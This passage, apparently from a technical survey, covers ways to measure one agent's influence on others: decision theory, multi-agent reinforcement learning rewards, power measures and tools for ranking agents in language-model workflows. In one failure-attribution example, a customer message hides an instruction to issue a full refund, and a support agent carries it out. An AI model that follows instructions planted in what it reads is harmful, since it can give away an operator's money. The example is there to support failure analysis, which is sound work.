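One-sided influence of this kind requires the agents to have different information, because under a single set of probabilities, if one act is independent of another, the second is also independent of the first. In another of Finnveden's examples, the agents stand in a circle, and before choosing, each usually learns what the neighbour on the right has done. Alice's choice can then give her little evidence about what that neighbour did, though the neighbour may still see her own choice as good evidence about Alice's.

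So d partly measures what an agent does not know. If someone told Alice what Bob had done, her perceived influence on him would fall to 0, although his act would be the same. A ranking of agents by d would therefore depend on what each agent had heard. Editing a program that both Alice and Bob ran would have the same effect whether or not she had heard the news, as long as the news did not change the program's input.

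### Whether mutual control makes a loop

If the agent controls her copy, by the same argument the copy controls her. A causal graph would need an arrow from each act to the other, forming a loop, but the usual rules for calculating the effects of an intervention assume there are no loops.

Soares avoids the loop by denying that either copy controls the other. Their shared algorithm determines what both do, so the graph has an arrow from the algorithm's output to each act and none between the acts. He compares the copies to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and uses the answer to decide on a bet. Later the other checks whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same division. It would be odd to say that the later, longer calculation caused the bet, even though both depend on the same arithmetic.

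For exact copies, Soares prefers to say that "you" refers to both, so the agent is acting in two places. Carlsmith replied that this usage was coherent, but that he could still imagine feeling a sense of control over someone else's choice, and that they might soon be arguing only about words. But the wording matters for a measure of influence. If the algorithm governs both acts, the full effect belongs to the algorithm, and we cannot assign it to one copy merely because that copy runs it.

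The solution works for exact copies because there is only one output to change, but it does not cover two different programs that reason about each other. If each program's rule is to do whatever it predicts the other will do, both could cooperate or both could defect, and the rules do not determine which. If one program's rule is instead to do the opposite of what it predicts, the two programs cannot both predict correctly. We would need to know how the programs reach their predictions to say what changing one output would do to the other.

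### What it means for a program to output something else

FDT depends on asking what would have happened if a program had given a different output. A deterministic program that is unaltered and working correctly can give only one output for a given input, so this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. If we know that the program outputs "defect", supposing that it outputs "cooperate" on the same input creates a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the copy would have cooperated and that it would have defected.

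Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it is unclear how to define the operation they need. They assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the program's output, and they say that finding such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* likewise concludes that FDT would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

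Defenders of reasoning about what would happen if a program gave a different output point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that the conjecture could not have been false. This comparison helps an agent who has not yet worked out her own output, but it is less helpful to someone who measures influence afterwards, when the output is already known.

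An engineer can give the question a definite meaning by editing the program's text, as in the committee example. This is an ordinary physical intervention, but different edits can produce the same new output. Suppose another committee member runs a different program that contains the same routine for estimating costs. The engineer could change the first program's vote to "no" by altering its last line, which would not affect the other program. The engineer could also get a "no" by correcting the shared routine wherever it occurs, but that might change the other program's vote as well. The first program's apparent influence on the other member therefore depends on which edit the engineer makes.

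Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure. They found that this did not remove the difficulty, because a predictor has modelled the procedure the agent actually uses, and they would still have to say how the prediction would change.

These uncertainties matter little for exact copies, because any edit that reverses the program's output in all three instances changes the result of the five-member vote. The choice of edit matters more for programs that share only some parts, and the rate of agreement was also a poor guide in those cases.

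### Counting one effect several times

If a ranking gives each of the three instances a score of 1, their scores for determining one result add up to 3. This total counts one change three times, because all three scores refer to the same alternative, in which the program gives a different output. With Parfit's four rescuers, a total larger than the whole was not a mistake, because each rescuer's claim was based on a different person leaving.

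If a fourth instance replaces one of the coin-tossers, the correlational scores of the program's instances add up to 4, even though the program already decided every result. The effect of switching one instance's vote falls from 1/4 to 0, because the other three already form a majority. Dividing the program's score equally among its instances would keep the total at 1, but the shares would not measure what any one instance could change.

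In the committee of five, an instance ranks above a coin-tosser whether we switch one vote or use the correlational score. In other committees, the two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose that seven members share nine votes, and a motion needs five to pass. Four members are instances of one program and have one vote each. The other three are independent, and two of them have two votes each while the third has one. The program and each independent member vote yes half the time.

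| What changes | Correlational score | Probability that the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| One instance's vote | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Any one independent member's vote or votes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The program's output | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The correlational score ranks every instance above every independent member. If we switch one member at a time, every instance ranks below every independent member, even the one who has only one vote, as each instance does. The program itself has more influence than any independent member.

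Someone who could tamper with only one machine would therefore do better to choose an independent member than an instance of the program, while someone who could edit the program would do better to edit it. The same choice of unit arises when several agents in a workflow run one base model. A ranking can list the program once, with an influence of 0.75, or list its four instances separately at 0.125 each. Listing each instance at 0.75 would put all four at the top of the ranking, though switching any one of them would change the result only one time in eight.

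## Learning agents rewarded for influencing each other

Researchers who have an agent's program can give it a different input, keep everything else the same, and see how its behaviour changes. They do this with reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some researchers have also made influence part of the reward, so their choice of how to measure influence affects what the agents learn to do.

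### Paying an agent for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents, each with its own neural network. At each step an agent received the reward

r = αe + βc

where e comes from the game, c is a payment for influence, and α and β are weights.

To calculate c for agent A, the researchers compare two sets of probabilities for what another agent, B, will do. One set takes into account what A has just done. The other is an average over everything A might have done, weighted by how likely A was to do it:

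p(b | s, u) = Σ p(b | ã, s, u) p(ã | s, u)

Here b is an action of B's, ã is a possible action of A's, s is what B can see, and u is the state of B's memory. If A actually did a, its payment for influencing B is:

c = Σ p(b | a, s, u) log [ p(b | a, s, u) / p(b | s, u) ]

The sum over B's possible actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical. If there are several other agents, A's rewards for influencing each of them are added together.

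Suppose B goes to look for apples with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stays still, and A does each half the time. Averaged over A's two options, B goes with probability 0.5. A's reward is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits, whether it moves or stays still. If B ignored A, the reward would be 0.

### Removing common causes

Two agents that see the same apple will both move towards it, like the buttons that followed one signal in the lamp example. Jaques and colleagues avoid rewarding this kind of agreement by changing A's action while keeping B's view and memory fixed. They keep memory fixed because both agents may be responding to an apple they saw several steps ago. B's network calculates the probabilities of B's actions from B's view, B's memory and A's action, so when only A's action changes, any difference in the probabilities comes from that change.

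This version requires access to B's network. It also requires A to act before B within each step, so influence can run in only one direction. In another version, each agent learns from its observations to predict the others' next actions, and uses these predictions to estimate its own influence. Common causes could mislead the agent, because it learns from observations instead of running tests on B's network.

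Jaques and colleagues argue from a causal graph that the estimate is still sound. A chooses its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its own view and memory, and the prediction model receives both as inputs. When A's view and memory are held fixed, the remaining variation in its action is random, so any association with B's next action reflects influence. Like any adjustment for a common cause, this works only if A sometimes acts differently in similar situations. The researchers rewarded influence only when B was in view, because predictions about distant agents were less accurate.

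### Apples, a river and a locked box

The agents played two games in which each apple was worth one point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, each agent does better by letting others clean or limit their picking, but all do better if everyone cooperates.

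| Method | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence reward, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward from learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Measured by the whole group's final scores, all three versions of the influence reward beat standard training in both games. None beat the earlier method in both, although that method had the advantage of letting agents see each other's rewards. Agents that could see the others' actions but got no reward for influence did better than agents with standard training but worse than those with the influence reward, so the benefit did not come only from having more information.

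In one *Cleanup* run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going to pick an apple. A second agent, which could not see the apple, changed its plans when the first one moved. This is real influence, because the second agent's network would have responded the same way if the first had moved for no reason.

In a simpler test, one agent was in a locked box that another could open. Agents with standard training never opened it, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. This shows that the reward works as designed, but not that influence is usually helpful. Agents in the two apple games could also fine each other 50 points, which might change a victim's behaviour as much as helping would. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways.

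They think this is less of a problem when agents influence each other by sending messages. The listener's choice of actions is trained only on the game's reward, so it should learn to ignore messages that do not help it. They found that agents who were influenced more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But these correlations are across runs with different training settings and random starting points. Good settings could make agents both better listeners and better at collecting apples, which would produce a correlation even if the messages did not help. The argument also assumes that agents meet repeatedly, so that listeners can learn to ignore a speaker that misleads them.

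### Why the average payment is a mutual information

The payment in a given situation depends on what A did. Averaging it over A's possible actions gives

Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) log [ p(b | a) / p(b) ] = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where every probability is also conditional on B's view and memory. The two sides are equal because p(a) p(b | a) is p(a, b), the probability of both actions together. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A's action and B's.

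Mutual information alone doesn't show which agent influences the other. Here, any influence runs from A, because A acts first and holding the view and memory fixed removes the common causes. The average still depends on how often A takes each action.

### A speaker who nearly always says the same thing

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, object that mutual information depends on how often the speaker sends each message. In their example, agent A can say u or v but almost always says u, and agent B always repeats what it hears. A completely controls B's reply, but the mutual information between A's message and B's reply is close to 0.

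Suppose A says u 99% of the time. Each u earns log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 bits and each v earns log(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits. If an experimenter chooses A's message instead, with u and v equally likely, the average is 1 bit, the highest average possible with two messages.

This can change a ranking. Suppose another speaker, C, says u and v equally often, and its listener repeats the message 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise:

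| Speaker | With the speaker's usual messages | With equally likely messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |

A has more power than C because it could determine its listener's reply at any time. But C exerts more influence in practice, because A rarely says anything that makes a difference.

The objection matters more for measuring influence than for rewarding it. An agent rewarded for influence would get a much larger reward for saying v than for saying u, so it would learn to say v more often. If nothing else affected its reward, its best policy would be to say each half the time, which would raise its average reward to 1 bit. Agents trained for another purpose have no such incentive, and their messages may remain very repetitive.

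In Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment, one agent received a description of a fruit and the other received descriptions of two tools. They exchanged messages, each a single symbol from a set of ten, until one of them chose a tool. Both earned a reward if it was the better tool for that fruit. Among agents without memory, those that could communicate chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 85% for those that could not.

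The researchers measured each message's effect by comparing the listener's response with its average response to ten equally likely messages. Without communication, the average effect was below 0.14 in both directions. With communication, it was 5.0 from the fruit player to the tool player and 3.9 in the other direction. These last two figures are too high. The average includes the response to the actual message with a weight of one tenth, so an exact calculation cannot exceed log 10 (2.3 with natural logarithms, 3.3 with base 2). The figures probably exceed this limit because the researchers estimated the average from ten randomly drawn messages, which may not have included the one sent. The messages clearly affected the listener, but it is less certain how much more influence the fruit player had.

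Measuring power with all messages equally likely also has drawbacks. If nine of the ten messages produce one response and the tenth produces another, the result is only 0.47 bits, although the speaker can choose freely between two responses. If the speaker never sent some of the messages in training, the listener has had no chance to learn a sensible response to them, so its reactions may only reflect how the network happened to be set up.

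### Measuring what an agent could do

Potential influence, as Janzing and colleagues define it, would be 1 bit in the example with nine equivalent messages, because it uses the most informative action probabilities instead of equal ones. Another name for this maximum is the channel capacity. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv used it to define an agent's empowerment:

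empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and the maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, with another agent's action in place of the state of the world.

POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined in work that began in 2019, is about achieving goals instead of carrying information. It applies to Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. For a state s,

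POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn at random, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from s onwards, with each later step counting for γ times as much as the one before. POWER is therefore how well the agent could do on average across the reward functions it might have.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also start from goals. They want an AI system to preserve and increase people's power without having to guess what each person wants. Their measure of one person's power is

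W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she had it, and the sum runs over all her possible goals. Squaring the probabilities gives more credit for reliable options.

The three measures can be compared for someone who makes one choice with permanent results. The POWER figures assume that the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

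| Options | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Four certain outcomes | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Two coin tosses, each between two different outcomes | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |

Empowerment is the same for a choice between two certain outcomes as for a choice between two coin tosses, because the decision gives one bit of information about the result in both cases. The other two measures are lower for the coin tosses, since someone who wants a particular outcome can get it only half the time.

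### Power depends on what others will do

Suppose a person is in a room with one door, and a robot holds the key. She has 1 bit of empowerment if the robot opens the door whenever she asks, and none if it ignores her, although her own abilities are the same in both cases. To calculate empowerment or POWER, we have to assume a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each of the other agents and treat it as part of the environment. Neither formula allows these policies to change because of what the agent does.

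Heitzig and Potham make these assumptions explicit. In their 2025 model, a person has fixed, possibly wrong beliefs about how other people behave. The robot calculates how likely that person is to succeed using its own estimate of what the others would do, averaged over the goals they might have.

The model treats her beliefs about the robot differently. She expects it to take whichever action is worst for her goal, except those it has promised to avoid. Suppose a robot will take her to the garden if she presses a button, but has made no promise about what the button does. If she wants to stay indoors, she doesn't press the button, and she succeeds. If she wants to go to the garden, she sees no advantage in pressing it, because the robot might do nothing. If she then presses it half the time, she reaches the garden with probability 0.5, and her power is log₂(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits. If the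 robot promises to respond, it behaves the same way as before, but she now always presses the button when she wants to go, and her power rises to 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham say they included this pessimism to give robots a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. A robot that maximises this measure would label its buttons and keep its promises, which is a good reason to use the measure as an objective. When used to describe how much power people have, it could underestimate the power of someone who already trusts the robot.

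In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) allow for any model of how people with a given goal behave. People in this version can react to the robot's past actions, but not to its policy, which they cannot see. Most of the new work derives the formulas from stated conditions, such as that an option with no chance of success should add nothing to a person's power. They prove that, in a single choice, their measure is at least as high as empowerment if people are fully rational and the extra credit for reliability is left out. The measure can be lower than empowerment for people who make mistakes, because empowerment assumes that a person can use all her options.

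The paper then combines individual scores in a way that favours the least powerful. With one natural setting of its formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while a person with 4 bits and another with none have a combined score of about −0.09. The paper is theoretical. It bases its predictions about how such an AI system would behave on simple imagined situations, and leaves practical tests to a companion paper.

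### When others can change their policies

An agent's influence may depend on whether other agents know about a change in its behaviour before they choose their own policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this dependence in causal graphs. Its structural causal games add each agent's decisions and payoffs to an ordinary causal model, along with the hidden random factors needed to answer counterfactual questions. An extended version also has a variable for each agent's policy, with arrows showing which policies depend on which others.

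This allows two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes an agent's action after all the agents have chosen their policies, so the others respond according to the policies they already have. A pre-policy intervention changes the agent's policy before the others choose theirs, so they can take the change into account.

In the example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to hire him. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but the firm sees only whether a worker went to university. Getting the job adds 5 to a worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy.

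The game has several Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. In one, no worker goes to university and the firm would refuse anyone who did. In another, every worker goes and the firm refuses anyone who did not. We can calculate how going to university affects the probability of being hired:

| Firm's policy | Hired if made to go | Hired if kept from going | Effect |
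|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy: hires only those who did not go | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Existing policy: hires only those who went | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| New policy, chosen after learning of the intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the firm knows that the worker had no choice, so it can't infer from his education how hard he works. With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy workers, its best policy is to hire everyone. The same act can therefore raise the worker's chances of being hired, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on which equilibrium the players are in and whether the firm can adapt.

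The worker's payoff changes too. Hammond and colleagues calculate that if he is made to go to university without the firm's knowledge, his expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5. If the firm knew in advance, his expected payoff would be 3.5. They also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. Because the game has several equilibria, they answer a causal question with a set of values instead of choosing one.

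Speaker A, who says u 99% of the time, has 1 bit of power over B only if B keeps its present policy. If an experimenter permanently replaced A's messages with coin tosses and B could go on learning, B would stop repeating them once another response earned it more reward. The effect A can have on B with one unexpected message would then be a poor guide to what A could achieve by changing its behaviour permanently.

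The influence reward is post-policy, since it uses B's current network. B's network continues to change during training, partly in response to A, but the reward at each step does not include the effect of A's action on B's future policy.

### Effects that pass through another agent

Even when policies stay fixed, other agents may respond to a changed action, and their responses may account for most of its effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) introduces a way to measure the part of the effect that comes from these responses. In one example, an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it.

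Suppose the system recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it, and the patient died. The patient would have lived if the system had recommended E. This could be because E works, or because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen a third treatment that works. The total effect of recommending E is the same in both cases, but E was a better recommendation only in the first.

To separate them, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

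- what actually happened, with the system recommending C
- what would have happened if it had recommended E
- a mixed version, in which the system acts as it actually did, but the clinician acts as he would have if it had recommended E

The clinician-specific effect is the probability that the patient survives in the mixed version, minus the actual outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death). If E works and the clinician would have accepted it, he also accepts the system's recommendation of C in the mixed version, so the patient still dies and the effect is 0. If he would have overridden E with a treatment that works, he also uses that treatment in the mixed version, and the effect is 1.

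The method can be applied to any group of agents over many steps. An older approach, path-specific effects, follows a change along chosen arrows of the causal graph. One version holds the AI system's later recommendations fixed and lets the clinician react only to the new recommendation. This gives an effect of 0 for a clinician who looks only at the patient's condition, even if a different first treatment would have changed that condition and therefore his later decisions. Adding the missing arrow fixes this but can give a positive effect for a clinician who never overrides anything.

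*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide an effect among the agents it passes through.

### How well the estimates hold up

Agent-specific effects usually cannot be calculated from observations alone, even with a correct causal graph. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that these effects can be calculated this way if each variable meets a condition called noise monotonicity. In the causal model, an agent's choice depends on the situation and a hidden random number. The condition requires that the agent's options can be ordered so that a higher number never moves the choice down the order, whatever the situation.

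The researchers tested how much the order of options matters in a simulation where they knew the true answers. Six agents moved through a network and tried to finish with two agents at each of three end points. In 500 failed attempts, the researchers found 854 single actions that would probably have led to success if an agent had taken them instead. Small errors in the agents' assumed policies did little harm to the estimates, but assuming the wrong order of options could make the estimates much worse.

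The sepsis experiment simulated both the patient and the clinician. The researchers varied how much the clinician trusted the AI system and looked at cases in which the patient died. They selected 9,197 alternative actions, by the system or the clinician, that would have raised the probability of survival by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI system's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of their benefit would have come from the clinician's response. This figure covers only actions that would have made a large difference in cases where the patient died, and the share among all recommendations could be quite different.

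The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation. This is correct, because a recommendation cannot help through a clinician who never intervenes. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point. The pattern was much the same with five other orders of the options. But the true causal model behind the sepsis simulation was unknown, so this agreement shows that the estimates are stable, not that they are accurate.

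## Ranking agents in language-model workflows

A language-model workflow is a group of agents that pass text messages to one another to produce one answer. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a programming workflow in which a planner chooses a method, a coder writes the program, a tester runs it on examples and a reviewer looks for mistakes. In some workflows the agents act in a fixed order, while in others an orchestrator agent decides which one acts next and puts together the final answer.

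Operators have several reasons to rank a workflow's agents. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAIR* that checking every agent's output for toxic content could triple the time the workflow takes, so it would help to check only the agents that most affect the answer. An operator may also want to know which agent caused a failure, which agent's instructions to improve, or which agents could run on a cheaper model.

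Because the agents communicate in text, an operator can record a run, change one message and rerun the rest of the workflow. This makes counterfactual measures much more practical here than for senators or pigeons, although correlational rankings still take less computation.

### What logs and message graphs can show

Ranking agents by the workflow's layout alone takes the least computation. The layout is drawn as a graph with a point for each agent and a line for each channel between two agents. Betweenness centrality counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Both measures describe where influence could flow, but they are the same for every query and would not change if the central agent merely forwarded every message.

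Logs also record what the agents wrote. Using logs from many runs, an observer can fit a model that predicts the final answer from the agents' outputs, then rank the agents by how much each one's output improves the prediction. But all the agents in a run work on the same query, so their outputs share a common cause. An agent whose output nobody reads can still predict the answer well if it tends to write the same things as an agent whose output affects the answer.

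Language models cannot reliably read a log and name the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark for this task. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), orders the available evidence by strength. Signs of progress, such as a completed subgoal, are the weakest. Tracing which messages the answer drew on is better, but it does not show whether the answer would have been worse without them. Showing that requires changing a message and running the workflow again.

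### Rewriting one agent's output

The Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker (CAIR), which Giloni and colleagues published in October 2025, does this for each agent in turn:

1. Run the workflow on a query and record every output.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite one agent's output so that it is as different as possible but still plausible.
3. Run the rest of the workflow from that point.
4. Compare the new answer, and the order in which agents acted, with the originals.

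To compare two texts, CAIR converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between the lists. The agent's score is:

0.6 × (F − kA) + 0.4 × W

F is the change in the final answer, A is the change the rewriting made to the agent's own output, and W is the number of edits needed to turn the old order of agents into the new one. The factor k is the share of the run that remains when the agent acts, counting its own turn, so in a chain of four agents k is 1 for the first and 1/4 for the last. If an agent acts more than once, CAIR keeps that agent's highest score.

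Subtracting kA is meant to correct for the size of the rewriting, but it also favours agents that act late. Suppose that in a chain of four agents, rewriting any agent's output changes both that output and the final answer by 0.6. F − kA is then 0 for the first agent and 0.45 for the last, even though they have the same effect. Giloni and colleagues noticed that late agents in chains ranked higher under every method they tried, so the formula is not the only cause of this pattern, though it would produce it by itself.

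The correction can rank an agent with no effect above one that has an effect. Suppose the last agent reads everything but ignores what the third agent wrote. The third agent then scores 0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. If rewriting the first agent's output changes the answer by 0.2, the first agent scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 workflows that they generated with language models. Ten were fixed chains, ten had an orchestrator, and ten had a router that chose one of three chains. Between them the workflows could perform 230 kinds of task. Nobody knew the true rankings, so the researchers used a ranking from logs as the reference. For each kind of task they recorded 150 runs, fitted a model to predict the answer, and divided the prediction among the agents with a method based on the Shapley value. The table shows how often each ranking matched the reference:

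| Ranking | Same top agent | Same top two | Same top three | Same full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIR | 76.1% | 81.0% | 62.6% | 29.3% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 49.3% | 19.0% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| Betweenness centrality | 43.0% | 14.0% | 33.6% | 6.0% |
| Random order | 15.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

In fixed chains, eigenvector centrality identified the reference's top agent more often than CAIR did (48% against 35%). In workflows with an orchestrator, CAIR and both centrality measures always identified the reference's top agent. CAIR tests orchestrators more strongly than other agents, because the rewriting model has to name a different agent to work next.

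The larger problem is that the reference ranking is itself correlational. If a common cause distorts the correlations in the logs, a correct counterfactual ranking should differ from the reference, so high agreement is weak evidence that CAIR measures influence. Two members of Giloni and colleagues' team reviewed cases where the rankings differed and preferred CAIR's 58% of the time. This modest margin reflects which agents seemed important to the reviewers, not a measured effect.

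A test on toxic content is more informative because it uses the rankings for a practical purpose. In nine workflows, the researchers checked only the top-ranked half of the agents. Checking the half chosen by CAIR's ranking saved 27.7% of the running time and lowered the rate of non-toxic outputs by 4.8%. The ranking from logs saved about as much time but lowered the rate by 11.1%. The researchers did not try checking a random half of the agents, so we don't know how much of CAIR's result came from its ranking.

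### Replaying a failed run

CAIR ranks agents by how much a large change to their outputs would matter, but someone investigating a failure wants to know which actual decision was responsible. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. A support agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before.

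Causal Agent Replay (June 2026) investigates such runs with five interventions:

- draw a step again from the same model
- force the agent to take a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent reads
- use a different model from that step on

After any of these, the agent decides all later steps again. Its decisions are partly random, so the program replays the run many times and gives a confidence interval for the change in the probability of a bad outcome.

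To find the step responsible for a failure, Shah resamples each step in turn. Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so a harmless first step can appear to matter because the real mistake may not recur in the replay. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes 0, the last point where resampling might have saved the run.

The step this rule selects depends partly on the number of replays. Suppose resampling the final step would save the run one time in a hundred. Twenty replays would usually show no effect, so the rule would select an earlier step. A thousand replays would almost certainly show the effect, so the rule would select the final step.

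Shah tested the method on simulated processes with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each had a 0.3 probability of going wrong when redrawn. Both had gone wrong in the failed run. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing can lower the probability by at most 0.91. Shapley values avoid this double counting, and Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third.

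These tests show that the calculations work on simple processes. Shah's demonstrations with language models used mock tools. The method scores individual steps, so an operator who wants to rank agents must still decide how to combine the scores for each agent's steps.

### Comparing a message with its alternatives

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also replay runs in *The Trace Is the State*, but to train the agents rather than to explain a failure. Their method, C3, estimates how good a message was compared with others the same agent might have sent. It holds the history before the message fixed, draws several alternatives from the agent, and runs the workflow to the end several times after each. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

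For example, suppose a planner produces four alternative plans. In four replays with each plan, the team succeeds 4, 2, 2 and 0 times. The first plan's credit is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67, and the last plan's is −0.67.

The credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the replay redraws any missing random parts from the right probabilities. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if anything else is missing from the record, such as the state of an outside website. They tested C3 on two agents, one that planned and one that solved the problem. With four replays per alternative, C3's rankings of the messages correlated at 0.69 with rankings from 16 separate replays. Rankings from two sets of 16 replays correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 did almost as well as it could. A model trained to predict the value of each message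 from the same runs reached 0.29.

C3's credits cannot rank the agents themselves, because each agent's credits average zero across its own alternatives. If a planner always writes equally good plans, every plan gets a credit of 0, even if the team would fail without a plan. Chen and colleagues use mutual information, as in the influence reward for learning agents, to test whether later agents respond to a message at all.

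*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's reward with its reward when one agent's contribution is removed, for example when a solver works without the thinker's notes. Chen and colleagues object that this measures the value of the agent's presence, not of its message. They show that, compared with C3, removal shifts the credit of all an agent's alternatives by the same amount, and that more replays do not reduce the shift. This is an error when training the agent to write better messages, but an operator deciding whether to keep the agent needs to know the value of its presence.

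### Removing an agent or changing it

Lu and colleagues examined how much such choices matter. In their formula, an agent's score is a weighted average of the difference that an intervention on the agent makes:

score of i = Σ w(S) [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of other agents that have already received the intervention, v is the workflow's average result, and the weights w(S) determine which sets count. A negative score means the intervention makes the result worse. Anyone using the formula must choose the intervention, the weights and the result to measure.

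The researchers tested four kinds of task: crafting items in a text version of Minecraft, office work, research questions and programming. Each workflow had four or five working agents, which worked alone, exchanged messages as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or both exchanged messages and reported to an orchestrator. In the main experiments, every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers estimated the scores from 100 tasks of each kind and tested their usefulness on 200 others.

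Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the cases. In every workflow with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator lowered success the most, with scores from −0.16 to −0.34. But replacing the orchestrator's model with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model from the same company, changed the score by only −0.04 to +0.03.

The coder in the programming workflow had removal scores of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two arrangements without an orchestrator, partly because no other agent could edit the program. The team needed the coder more than any other agent, but improving the coder's instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03, so it had little room for improvement.

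An operator who wants to improve instructions should therefore not choose agents by their removal scores. When Lu and colleagues chose one agent to receive improved instructions, average success was 44.2% if they chose by removal score and 48.0% if they chose by the measured effect of the new instructions. The second method requires writing new instructions for every agent first, but an operator may not want to use them all. In the Minecraft tasks, improving three agents gave 44.2% success and improving all of them gave 41.5%. Improving only three also used 25% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and operators pay for.

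Scores obtained by replacing an agent's model also depend on the replacement. Lu and colleagues tried five replacements in the Minecraft tasks and found that the agents' ranking varied, especially near the bottom. The smallest replacement, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so using it was much like removing the agent.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict what would happen without an agent, which would avoid running the workflow again with the agent removed. They compared the predictions with real removals. In the Minecraft tasks, the predictions were wrong 30–52% of the time, usually because the model predicted success for a reduced team that failed. For research questions with agents working alone, the predictions ranked the possible teams nearly backwards, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. They were better for some programming workflows, where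 it was obvious that a team without a coder would fail. Stronger models did not consistently predict better.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical workflow

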